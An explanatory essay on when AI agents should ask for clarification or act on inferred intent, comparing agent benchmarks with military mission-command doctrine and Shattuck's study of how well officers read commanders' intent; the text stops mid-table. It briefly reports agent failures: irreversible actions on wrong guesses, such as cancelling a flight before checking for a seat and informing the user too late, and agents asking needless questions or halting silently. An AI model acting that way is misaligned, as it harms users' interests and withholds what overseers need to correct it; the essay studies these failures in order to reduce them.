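# When an AI agent should ask for clarification and when it should act on inferred intent

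## What is an agent deciding when it asks or acts?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. It searches files, fills in web forms, runs code or sends messages. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests matter but who give the model no orders. An agent can have several principals at once, such as a company that builds a customer-service product on Claude and the customer who uses it.

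Principals leave details out of their instructions for brevity or without noticing, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes, so their requests often have more than one plausible reading. Context usually shows which reading is meant. An instruction is ambiguous when two or more readings still fit both the words and the context, and those readings call for different actions. If someone asks for "the latest sales figures" and two files fit the description but hold the same numbers, the agent has nothing to decide, even though the wording is loose.

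Inferred intent is what the agent concludes the principal wants beyond what the principal said. Askell and Carlsmith divide it into immediate desires, final goals and background standards. They say a model should read immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Final goals are the aims behind the request, such as a program that works as a whole, so a model that is fixing one bug should point out others it notices, though not necessarily fix them. Background standards are preferences the principal might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. An agent that refused to infer any of this could hardly carry out an instruction. The open question is how far it should trust a particular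 inference before acting on it.

### Two Jordans

A manager tells an agent, "Send the contract to Jordan." The contacts list has two Jordans the manager could plausibly mean, one at the client firm and one in the company's finance department. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how language models treat unclear questions, classifies this kind of ambiguity, in which several entities share one name, as "identity".

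Suppose first that the agent sends the contract by sharing a link, which the manager can revoke. Now suppose instead that the contract is confidential and the agent emails it as an attachment, which nobody can recall. The words are the same, the two Jordans are the same, and so is the evidence for each of them. Only the price of a wrong guess has changed. (Even the link is not perfectly reversible. Revoking it ends access, but it does not make the wrong Jordan forget a page already read. It counts as reversible so long as someone is likely to catch the mistake early, or the contents would do little harm in the wrong hands.)

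Chatbots rarely put anyone in this position. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that a chatbot's mistake is a piece of text, which the user can read, correct or throw away, whereas an agent's mistake changes a record, a payment or somebody else's inbox. An agent's errors also build on each other, because each step relies on assumptions made in earlier ones. And an agent that acts on a guess typically doesn't tell the user what it didn't know, so the manager may not learn that there is a second Jordan until that Jordan replies.

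### Why an instruction leaves room for doubt

*HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for whether coding agents ask for help when they need it, sorts the gaps in an instruction by cause. Sometimes information is missing, as in a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without specifying how short a quick stop is. Sometimes the request has several readings, as with "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. Instructions can also contradict each other, as when a request for statistics about northern California schools goes on to name southern ones.

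A request to send a contract can have each of these problems. "Send the contract" lacks a recipient. "Send the contract to Jordan" is ambiguous if there are two Jordans. "Send the contract to Jordan today" contradicts a standing instruction if the company requires lawyers to approve every contract before it goes out and they haven't approved this one. The right question depends on the problem. If the recipient is missing, the agent should ask an open question, and if there are two Jordans, it should ask which one. If the instructions conflict, asking the manager which one they meant may not help, since the answer may be "both". The agent has to point out the conflict and ask which instruction takes priority.

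Contradictions often come from having two principals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives the example of a company that instructs the model to respond only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The company may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers speak other languages, or it may have wanted English regardless. According to the document, the model should work out which is more plausible and, if the context doesn't help, might reply formally in both languages. If the company's and customer's goals truly conflict, the model should side with the company, with exceptions such as when obeying would actively harm the customer.

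These categories can overlap. For example, "Jordan" could also be described as a missing surname. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses five categories instead: linguistic, intent, contextual, epistemic and interactional ambiguity. Interactional ambiguity covers vague, off-topic or contradictory replies from the user, which can leave an agent's question unanswered. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, defines underspecification by its effect instead of its cause. An instruction is underspecified if an expert could not produce a successful solution without the missing information.

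Doubt can also arise partway through a task. Elfeki and colleagues designed their tasks so that the agent discovers the gaps mostly as it explores its environment. An agent with a contract to send may not find the second Jordan until it opens the contacts list, or a second version of the contract until it opens the folder. It therefore has to decide repeatedly during a single task whether to ask or act.

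### Wishes, facts and permission

Who can settle an agent's doubt depends on what the doubt is about. The agent may be unsure what the manager wants, such as which Jordan they mean, and only the manager knows that. It may be unsure of the facts, such as whether an address still works or a file is the final version, and it can often check these itself. Or it may be unsure what the company permits, such as whether a confidential contract may be sent outside the company on this manager's instruction. That decision belongs to whoever holds the authority, who may not be the manager.

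Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian draw nearly the same lines, under the names specification gap, verification gap and authority gap, and match each with a response:

- For a specification gap, the agent asks a narrow question that names the missing item. Their example is close to the Jordan case: "give Sarah a bonus", with no word on which Sarah, how much or why.
- For a verification gap, the agent runs one limited check, then either continues or hands the matter to a person.
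- For an authority gap, the agent prepares everything, states exactly what it is about to do, and waits for explicit approval.

Their definition of a specification gap is based on what the tool requires, such as an employee number or an amount, so it can miss a guess between two candidates. An email tool requires an address, and once the agent has picked one of the two Jordans, that field is full and a check for empty fields finds nothing wrong. The check would catch the guess only if it registered that there were two candidates.

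Other papers distinguish two kinds of problem. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software engineering with agents, describes a requirement gap between what people intend and what the written requirements state, which takes human judgement to close. It separates this from a model gap between the world and one's model of it, which takes evidence to close. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, objects to agents that report a single confidence score, because the score mixes different sources of uncertainty. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts, in which case it should choose carefully, or because the user gave no size or colour, in which case it should ask.

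In practice, these kinds of doubt overlap. Past emails may show that the Jordan at the client firm has been negotiating this contract for weeks, and that fact is good evidence of what the manager wants. But searching can't settle the manager's wishes if nobody wrote them down. And even if the agent is quite sure that the manager means the Jordan at the client firm, it may have no authority to send that Jordan a confidential file.

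### What the agent can do about it

The choice is wider than asking or acting.

| Option | In the Jordan case |
|---|---|
| Act | Send the contract to the likelier Jordan |
| Look the answer up | Search contacts, calendar and past emails for signs of which Jordan is handling the contract |
| Ask | Put a question to the manager and wait for the reply |
| Report and proceed | Tell the manager which Jordan is about to get the contract, and send it unless the manager objects |
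| Take a reversible first step | Draft the email and leave it unsent, or share a link that the manager can revoke |
| Halt | Stop the sending, or the whole task, until someone with authority decides |

An agent should normally try to look the answer up first, because a lookup takes little effort and changes nothing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when to hold back, sorts an agent's tools into lookup tools that read, verify tools that check a condition, and commit tools that change something. Only a commit tool can send the contract to the wrong person. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its question-asking model not to ask about data that the agent could retrieve with its tools. Vijayvargiya and colleagues make a similar division for programming work between the files that need editing,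 which the agent can find by searching the code, and details of how the program should behave, which often have to come from the user.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) contains a rule for almost exactly this task. An agent wrote the rule after a tool rejected its attempt to email people using their names instead of their addresses. Under the rule, the agent should look up each name in the contacts. If several people match, it should pick the best match by exact name, city or most recent contact, and log the choice. If the match is still ambiguous, it should ask. This is reasonable for a revocable link, but having written to one Jordan more recently than the other is weak evidence for deciding who should receive a confidential attachment.

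Report and proceed works only if the report states the agent's guess and reaches the manager in time to correct it. "Sending the contract to Jordan at the client firm in ten minutes" does both, while "Sending the contract to Jordan now" doesn't show which Jordan the agent chose and leaves no time to object. Liu and colleagues describe agents that report too late. A user tells them to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They cancel first, find no suitable seat, and then inform the user, who now has no flight. The agents could have avoided this without asking the user anything by checking for seats before cancelling.

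A reversible first step can partly replace a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a user can easily correct the assistant afterwards, the correction will provide much of the information that a question would have. This supports sharing the link and telling the user, but it doesn't support sending the attachment, because a correction would come too late.

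An agent can also respond to every interpretation at once. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* proposes that a model give several answers, each with the interpretation it rests on, much like the reply in both English and French. This suits written answers but rarely suits actions. For example, sending the confidential contract to both Jordans guarantees that the wrong one gets it.

Halting differs from asking because the decision may pass to someone other than the principal, or wait indefinitely. An agent should halt when it lacks permission, or when nobody answers and a mistake would be serious. It should not halt silently, though. Liu and colleagues give no credit to an agent that simply stops partway, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the person who takes over to learn what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what now needs deciding.

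### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can make a mistake by asking when its best reading of the request is right (a needless question) or by acting when that reading is wrong (a wrong guess).

A wrong guess can waste a lot of work even when nothing irreversible happens. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that works for a long time on a quarterly report before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One early question would have saved all of that work. A needless question wastes less time than a wrong guess, but Elfeki and colleagues remark that an agent that asks enough of them is slower than doing the job by hand. The principal may also tire of the questions and answer an important one carelessly. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should ask for clarification where there is genuine ambiguity, but should not ask more than necessary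 on simple tasks. This leaves the agent to judge where the line between the two falls.

Reducing wrong guesses tends to increase unnecessary questions, and vice versa. When the agent chooses, it doesn't know whether its reading of an instruction is right. It has only evidence, which is strong for some instructions and weak for others, so it needs a cut-off above which it acts and below which it asks. Raising the cut-off prevents some wrong guesses, but it also makes the agent ask in cases where it would have guessed correctly, because the agent can't tell those cases apart when it chooses. Lowering the cut-off does the reverse. An agent that always asks never guesses wrong but is a nuisance, while one that never asks risks mistakes such as sending a confidential file to the wrong Jordan. Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark so that neither extreme scores well. They pair each task that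 the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one in which it should hold back, and credit the agent only if it gets both right.

The trade-off holds for a fixed amount of evidence and a fixed level of skill in weighing it. More evidence can reduce both errors at once, which is another reason to read the email thread before asking the manager. Better judgement of what is unclear can also reduce both, and models have room to improve at this. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that they often flag clear programming requirements as ambiguous.

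How confident an agent should be before acting without asking depends on the stakes. If the evidence favours the Jordan at the client firm, but not overwhelmingly, the agent may sensibly share the link with that Jordan and tell the manager. On the same evidence, it should ask before sending the confidential attachment. An agent that considered only the instruction's ambiguity would treat both cases alike. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object on these grounds to the common method of asking until uncertainty falls to a fixed level, which ignores how much an answer would improve the result, how much the question burdens the user, and whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. Decision theory can combine these considerations into a threshold for asking.

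### Why look at armies?

Armies faced this problem long before software developers did. A commander cannot foresee everything a subordinate will meet, and the subordinate cannot always call back: radios fail, the enemy jams them, or the opportunity passes before an answer arrives. Many armies therefore use an approach called mission command, in which they tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and let them choose the method. A subordinate who knows the purpose but meets a situation the order doesn't cover has to choose between acting on inferred intent, reporting, and waiting, and each option can put lives at risk. Armies have written rules for this choice, trained people to make it, and studied the results. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can usually message its principal in seconds, though the principal may be asleep or may have delegated the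 job precisely to avoid messages. A subordinate has also often trained for years alongside the people who give the orders, while an agent may know its principal only from a few lines of text.

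## What does military doctrine tell a subordinate to do when orders no longer fit?

Doctrine is the official guidance that an armed force writes for its members on how to fight and command. It shows what armies want subordinates to do, but doesn't prove that doing it works. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) discusses the subordinate's choice when orders no longer fit in unusual detail. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reports that the army revised the manual to reflect lessons learned since 2012. One lesson was that the earlier edition had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a function, and leaders came to expect different things from it. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a group in the US Army's command for Europe and Africa, still listed the 2019 edition that March.

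### From Moltke to the present manuals

After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian officers spent decades debating how to command large armies spread over great distances. They realized that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, thought that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted commanders to issue only essential orders, naming the objective and each unit's mission, and to leave the tactics to subordinates. He warned that a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and ended up with more than he could do. The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888, and the approach became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

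The US Army's field regulations of 1905 held that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". They advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when its author could not foresee the circumstances in which the subordinate would carry it out. Slow communication was therefore part of the original case for letting subordinates choose their method. By 1941 the army's field manual also warned that "inaction and neglect of opportunities" would earn more severe censure than an error of judgement.

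Several armed forces have now officially adopted versions of the approach. The British Army's *Land Operations*, its core doctrine from 2017 until May 2022, calls mission command the army's command philosophy. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) traces it to Moltke and repeats his advice to give subordinates only the information they cannot work out for themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) describes it as "promoting initiative but responsive to superior direction". A subordinate can usually both take initiative and respond to direction, but not when the orders no longer make sense and the superior is out of reach.

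### What the commander has to state first

A subordinate can act on the purpose of an operation only if somebody has explained it. The commander does this in a short statement called the commander's intent. According to the US Army, it should express the purpose of the operation and the end state the commander wants, clearly enough that subordinates can achieve the result without further orders when the plan fails. The format is up to the commander, but it may include:

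- the purpose, meaning the broader aim that the operation serves, beyond the reason given for the unit's own task;
- key tasks, which the force as a whole must perform, such as controlling a piece of terrain, each with its own purpose;
- the end state, which describes how the commander's own force should stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civilians when the operation ends.

A commander's statement of intent should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember without the order in front of them. It must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up.

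Suppose a brigade commander intends to have the brigade and its vehicles across a river by noon, so that the division can cut a road on the far side before the enemy retreats along it. One company has orders to seize a bridge by dawn. When it arrives, the bridge has collapsed, but the enemy has left a ford two kilometres downstream unguarded. The company can't carry out its order, even though the wording is clear. It can still infer from the commander's intent that any substitute for the bridge must be a crossing that vehicles can use before noon.

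The company's order was clear but stopped fitting when the situation changed, whereas an agent with two Jordans in its contacts list has an instruction that was unclear from the start. Under the doctrine, subordinates should clear up an unclear order before the operation begins and use initiative mainly after that.

The rest of the order also leaves room for departures. The US Army calls for mission orders, which leave the method open and omit anything that standard procedures already cover. The map markings should include enough checkpoints and reference lines for units to coordinate when one has to deviate from the plan.

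An intent can be shorter still when the people receiving it know their work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US helicopter crews supported rescue and medical teams for a week on the instruction "go help Americans", which would have meant much less to crews who had never flown a rescue. The US Air Force cites the episode as a model of mission command, and says elsewhere that greater competence and trust allow a more concise intent.

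### The duty to depart from orders

The US Army requires subordinates to exercise what it calls disciplined initiative. They follow their orders and keep to the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation. The enemy may do something unexpected, a more serious threat may appear, or an opportunity may offer a better chance of success than the original plan. Subordinates then adjust to achieve the commander's intent, and report the new situation when they can. A company commander who waited at the broken bridge for instructions, with the ford open and the radio dead, would therefore be failing in a duty.

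Under the manual, subordinates should consider at least two questions before they depart from orders, namely whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of desynchronising the operation. Desynchronising means upsetting arrangements that other units depend on. An action that furthers the intent can still get people killed if other units aren't expecting it. The ford may lie in a neighbouring battalion's area, for example, and that battalion's artillery may be about to shell it. Engineers with bridging equipment may also be driving to the wrong place already.

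What subordinates should do depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, they should try to tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity will soon pass, they must depart from their orders. If they are unsure whether to contact the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, provided they can stay within the commander's intent.

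Under US Army doctrine, subordinates in ordinary conditions should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses permission. The Army wants them to practise this routinely so that their first experience of acting on intent doesn't come during a crisis or when a radio is broken.

These rules are spread over several paragraphs of prose. Together with the limits on law, authority and risk, they amount to this procedure:

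1. Follow the orders for as long as they suit the situation.
2. If they no longer do, if there are none, or if an unforeseen threat or opportunity appears, look for an action that furthers the higher commander's intent. If there isn't one, refer the matter upward.
3. Rule out anything unlawful. Refer upward anything that exceeds one's authority or the risk that the commander has allowed.
4. Weigh the benefit of the action against the risk of disrupting what other units are doing.
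5. If time and communications permit, report the new situation and the intended action, then go ahead unless the commander refuses.
6. If the commander is out of reach, or the opportunity will pass before an answer arrives, act.
7. If in doubt about whether to make contact or seize a fleeting opportunity, act, provided that the action is within the intent.
8. After acting without contact, report as soon as possible.

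If the radio works, the company commander reports that the bridge is down and the ford is open, and that the company will cross there at half past five unless the brigade objects. The brigade can then hold back the artillery and send the engineers to the ford. If the radio is dead and enemy trucks are approaching the ford, the company crosses at once and sends a runner to tell the brigade.

The US Army doesn't say how to weigh the two tests against each other, so the subordinate must judge how much benefit justifies how much disruption. The wording on reports also varies. One paragraph speaks of a "recommended course of action", which sounds like a proposal awaiting approval, while under the later one, silence counts as consent. If the brigade commander is too busy to reply, a company that reads the rule the first way will still be waiting at the river when the enemy trucks arrive.

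The preference for action in step 7 is also limited to doubt about whether to call or to act. It doesn't settle doubt about what the commander wants. A company commander who can't tell whether the brigade needs a crossing for vehicles or only for infantry can't establish that the ford is within the intent, so they can't rely on that rule.

Subordinates will follow such rules only if they expect support when a reasonable decision turns out badly. The US Army tells commanders to support subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training, before the unit goes into combat. It also holds that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility. The British Army wants superiors to support a subordinate's decision and overrule it only if it is unsuitable. According to the US Air Force, punishing commanders for things they could not reasonably control encourages them to protect themselves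 by keeping authority to themselves.

The US Army accepts risk-taking but not gambling, which it defines as staking the force without reasonable information about the outcome. It also warns that waiting for perfect information may increase the risk, and the British Army considers it often less risky to act quickly than to give adversaries more time. This argument for speed is strongest when an enemy is using the delay, and much weaker when the only harm from waiting is lost time.

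### Questions belong before the operation

The US Army wants commanders to prepare their intent personally and, when possible, deliver it face to face, so that listeners can clear up specific points at once. It also wants juniors to be able to contradict their superiors without fear of reproach. The British Army makes commanders responsible for ensuring that subordinates have understood. The US Air Force makes both sides equally responsible, so a subordinate who leaves the briefing with an unasked question shares the fault for what follows.

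In a backbrief, the subordinate explains before the operation how he or she understands the order and plans to carry it out, and the commander listens for mistakes. This is a better check than asking "Is that clear?", because someone who has misread an order usually thinks it is clear.

A US Army manual reprints an early exchange of this kind from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 the Union commander Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, asking him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and to damage the enemy's war resources. Grant did not set a plan of campaign, but asked Sherman to submit one as early as he could. Six days later Sherman replied, restating both aims and promising not to let side issues draw him away from them. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. In the passages the manual quotes,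 Grant had written only of working all parts of the army together. Sherman had inferred this additional task from that, and his letter let Grant check the inference before the campaign began.

A question is easier to resolve before an operation, when the commander is available, the units are not yet moving, and other people's plans can still change. The US Air Force therefore advises thorough communication in advance, so that subordinates can adapt when feedback breaks down. Much of the freedom that doctrine gives subordinates depends on these early conversations. It also depends on subordinates understanding the commander's intent as well as they think they do, an assumption that researchers have tested.

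### When commanders keep tighter control

A commander has some say in how much freedom a subordinate has to act on inferred intent. The US Army wants commanders to allow as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits. To judge this, they consider the mission, the enemy, the terrain and weather, the time and troops available, the civilians in the area, the level of risk, how closely units must coordinate, and any constraints from higher headquarters. They also consider the rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force, and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is. Finally, they consider how cohesive and well trained the unit is, how much they trust it, and how well everyone understands the situation.

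A well-trained unit that has served under the same commander for a year may need only an objective, while one that joined yesterday may need detailed instructions for the same task, though its soldiers are no less intelligent. The British Army expects commanders to know which subordinates will thrive with few constraints and which need more direction.

The need for close coordination is the clearest reason for tight control. The US Army's examples of operations that need it are breaching obstacles with several kinds of unit, landing troops by helicopter, and crossing a water obstacle. Pursuing a retreating enemy needs less coordination and leaves more room for initiative. Control can also change within an operation. A helicopter landing needs precise timing until the troops are on the ground, and then they can have more freedom.

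The company at the broken bridge is taking part in one of the most tightly controlled operations on that list. It still has a duty to act, because the US Army expects initiative even in a highly controlled operation when the orders no longer make sense. But the risk of disrupting other units is greater in such an operation, so it is more important to report before crossing.

Time pressure can justify either more initiative or tighter control. Under the US Army's rules for initiative, a shortage of time is a reason to act without asking. But the US Army also says that combining effects within a limited time may require central control, and the British Army includes how time-critical a task is among the factors that may call for greater control. Acting without asking makes sense when an opportunity would vanish during the wait for permission. But when three units must arrive at the same minute,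 one that improvises may ruin the plan for the other two.

The US Air Force excludes some work from mission command almost entirely. It regards decentralised execution as unsuitable where consistency and uniformity are essential, such as in nuclear operations and certain offensive cyber or space operations. Commanders may also reserve decisions for themselves to reduce strategic risk, to preserve resources, or because subordinates lack the ability or information to decide.

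It acknowledges that such control can do harm in the wrong setting. During Linebacker II, the 1972 bombing campaign over North Vietnam, Strategic Air Command applied the strict central planning it had developed for nuclear war. Its headquarters in Nebraska repeatedly sent formations of B-52 bombers over Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and ignored what returning crews had learned. The enemy shot down or damaged 24 bombers.

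### When to stop or refer the decision upward

Most of the conditions for stopping appear in doctrine as limits on initiative. A subordinate who reaches one of these limits is no longer allowed to rely on their own judgement and has to refer the decision to someone who can make it.

| Condition | What the subordinate should do | Basis in doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| The action falls outside the commander's intent | Refer it upward | US Army: the intent sets the limits of initiative |
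| The risk exceeds what the superior allows | Ask the superior to accept the risk or change the task | US Air Force: subordinates cannot accept risk beyond the superior's limit |
| The decision belongs to someone else | Refer it to whoever holds the authority | US Air Force: mission command grants no authority beyond the commander's own; British Army: subordinates must not exceed theirs |
| Other units depend on close coordination, and there is time to ask | Report before departing from the plan | US Army: weigh the risk of desynchronisation, and communicate if time permits |
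| The action would be unlawful | Do not carry it out | US Army: decisions and actions must comply with applicable law and the rules of engagement |

A risk limit works only if subordinates know what it is. The US Air Force warns that rigid limits can prevent a trusted subordinate from reacting in time, but it still forbids subordinates to exceed their superior's risk tolerance. Risks can also differ between levels of command. A company commander deciding whether to cross a ford sees the danger to the company, while the brigade may worry that the ford is close to a neutral country's border. The Air Force therefore tells commanders to explain what counts as a risk at their own level, because a subordinate may otherwise accept a risk without seeing its wider consequences.

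Authority is separate from both risk and intent. Some decisions stay with a senior commander unless an order specifically delegates them, however obvious the right answer may look to the person on the spot. *Truppenführung*, the German army's field manual of the 1930s, likewise forbids a commander to leave to subordinates decisions for which he alone is responsible.

The legal condition applies to both the original order and any departure from it. The US Army requires commanders, staffs and subordinates to comply with American and international law, and sometimes with the law of the host country. This is the only condition a superior cannot waive. A commander can accept more risk or widen a subordinate's authority, but cannot make an unlawful act lawful. When the law is uncertain, a subordinate has more reason to ask, and the US Army counts legal and ethical ambiguity among the factors that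 determine how much control a commander should keep.

Stopping can also be dangerous. The US Air Force illustrates the risk of withholding authority with a case from 1994, when French troops under fire near Bihac, in Bosnia, waited hours for approval of air support.

### When the intent itself is wrong

In every rule so far, the commander's intent is the standard for judging an action. *Land Operations* gives subordinates an "absolute responsibility to act to achieve the superior commander's intent". They should adapt their plans when the situation changes, without asking permission, but the intent remains fixed.

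Jason Thomas, a retired Australian armoured corps officer, objects to the word "absolute" in Wavell Room's *Where to Mission Command?* He asks whether the responsibility remains if the commander is wrong, or if the situation has changed so much that the intent is nonsense. He thinks the doctrine of English-speaking armies still assumes that the higher intent is right, the US manual even more so than the British one. He would prefer a guiding principle based on independent decisions and attention to changes in the situation.

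His charge against the US manual is only partly fair. The US Army wants information to flow both up and down, and it wants subordinates to know the intent two levels above them. If the brigade's intent no longer makes sense, the company commander can still ask what the division is trying to achieve. Cutting the road may no longer require a river crossing. But this fails when both levels have made the same mistake, and the paragraphs on initiative contain no instruction for that case. The US Air Force comes closer to an answer, saying that intent is not static and needs continual feedback, and that mission-type orders work best when the assumptions behind the intent are likely to remain valid.

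A 2022 edition has since replaced the British Army text that Thomas criticised. Two versions of the Army's principles issued in 2024, one from the British Army (2024) and one in the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991*, refer to "the responsibility to act" without calling it absolute. Summaries often drop adjectives, so this is weak evidence that the doctrine changed.

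German practice gives subordinates more room to argue. According to an article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, they may ask for clarification, for different resources or timings, or for a change to the objective. They may also disregard guidance they judge inconsistent with the situation. The article's reason is that it would be unfair to hold subordinates responsible for a task they had no right to question, reject or adjust. Once the discussion is over, they must do their best to carry out the task.

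A footnote to the article describes a sergeant objecting to an order in the middle of a battle. In May 1940 Sergeant Walther Rubarth's small team had fought through several French defensive lines when an officer ordered him to take up a defensive position. Rubarth replied that a neighbouring division was stuck on the riverbank and that his men could get behind the troops holding it up. He won the argument, then briefed his men and attacked successfully. Armies tend to preserve stories in which the dissenter was right, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the right to object than as evidence for it.

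*Truppenführung* allowed that freedom of action only so far as it did not endanger the whole plan. The Bundeswehr, Germany's present armed forces, still requires obedience, but its *Befehl und Gehorsam* ("Command and Obedience") describes obedience as carrying out the commander's intention fully, conscientiously and without delay. This binds the soldier to the intention more than to the wording of the order.

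German soldiers have a duty to question whether their orders are right, as well as whether they will work. After the Second World War, West Germany built its new army on *Innere Führung*, a philosophy of leadership designed to stop soldiers from again becoming tools of oppression. According to the article on The Forge, this philosophy obliges soldiers to keep reassessing whether their task is constitutional, lawful and moral. Australia adopted mission command without *Innere Führung*. Its soldiers must follow lawful orders and have no comparable leeway to vary or ignore one that no longer fits. The article argues that subordinates need a legal right to challenge a superior formally, because otherwise rank settles the disagreement.

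## How accurately do subordinates read their commander's intent?

A subordinate who departs from orders to serve the commander's intent needs to have read that intent correctly. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested how often company commanders read it correctly. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) reports that the company commanders' decisions matched what their superiors wanted in about half the cases, or about a third on a stricter count.

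### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises

Four active-duty US Army battalions took part, each represented by its commander and four company commanders. The exercise ran as follows:

1. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. With a week to prepare, the commander and staff wrote a battalion order, including a statement of intent.
2. The company commanders took another week to write their own orders, then briefed them back to the battalion commander.
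3. An investigator read both sets of orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the company could no longer complete its mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commander stated how each company commander ought to respond.
5. The company commanders read the same reports and thought aloud on video while they decided.
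6. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether each response matched.

The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

Sixteen company commanders each received two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' decisions matched their intent in 17 of these (53 per cent). The researchers discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only after misreading the information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches (34 per cent).

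The three coincidences matter to anyone who scores decisions by their results. An agent that missed the second Jordan in the contacts list but happened to send the contract to the right one would also seem to have understood what the user meant.

With only 32 episodes, both percentages are rough. If the episodes were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 36 to 69 per cent for the commanders' count and from about 20 to 52 per cent for the stricter one. But each company commander supplied two episodes, and all eight in a battalion depended on one commander's order and judgement, so a single badly written order could lead to misreadings in all eight. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between episodes within a battalion, the 32 carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the first interval widens to roughly 29 to 76 per cent. Four battalions are too few to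 estimate that correlation well. The exercise is good evidence that misreadings were common in these units, but poor evidence for any particular rate in armies generally.

All sixteen officers had given a backbrief, which under doctrine is the check for catching misunderstandings before an operation. But a backbrief covers only the plan, and Shattuck's situation reports described situations in which the plan no longer worked. In the river-crossing example, a company commander could brief the seizure of the bridge perfectly and still believe that a crossing for infantry alone would satisfy the brigade, and nobody would discover the misunderstanding until the bridge fell.

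### What the successful officers did

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the statement of intent. Beyond that, they failed in different ways:

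- One decided to move the company when there was no time to finish the move, so the enemy would have caught it in the flank.
- Some had information about enemy units and left it out of their picture of the battle.
- Some stuck to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger aim at risk.
- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently from their battalion commander.

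Only some of these are failures to read intent. The officer who ran out of time may have known exactly what the battalion commander wanted and chosen a bad way to get it. So a low score alone doesn't show that the intent was unclear or that a better statement would have helped.

The officers who waited most resemble an agent that asks too much. They were uncertain about the situation, but the researchers thought the statement of intent gave them enough to decide. More facts about the enemy might have made them more comfortable without changing the right decision. An officer who was unsure what "delay" meant to the battalion commander would have had a better reason to call.

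The researchers found no sign that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders read their commanders' intent better. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. With sixteen people, the study could have detected only a strong effect, but the result still counts somewhat against the assumption that shared service produces shared understanding without further effort.

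### One expected answer or a range of good ones?

In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), the Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart objects to the way Shattuck scored the decisions. The battalion commanders first named the response they expected and then compared their subordinates' responses with it. Stewart points out that this measures agreement with one solution rather than whether a decision lay within the intent, which might permit several.

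Suppose the brigade commander hears that the bridge has collapsed and expects the company to use the ford downstream. The company commander instead seizes an intact railway bridge upstream, which can also carry the brigade's vehicles across before noon. This is a mismatch under Shattuck's scoring but a success under Stewart's, because the brigade gets what it needs in time.

Stewart connects the two standards to a distinction that the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes draw between "problem solving" and "problem bounding" armies. Orders in a problem-solving army lead subordinates towards a particular solution, while those in a problem-bounding army set limits within which subordinates find their own. Alberts and Hayes class the US Army as problem solving and the British Army as problem bounding. Stewart thinks that Shattuck's method reflects the American approach and that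 the same experiment in a problem-bounding army might produce more successes.

The published counts allow a rough calculation of how much the standard matters, assuming the three "substantially different" decisions were within the intent, as the battalion commanders' approval suggests.

| What counts as success | Episodes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander calls it a match | 17 (53%) |
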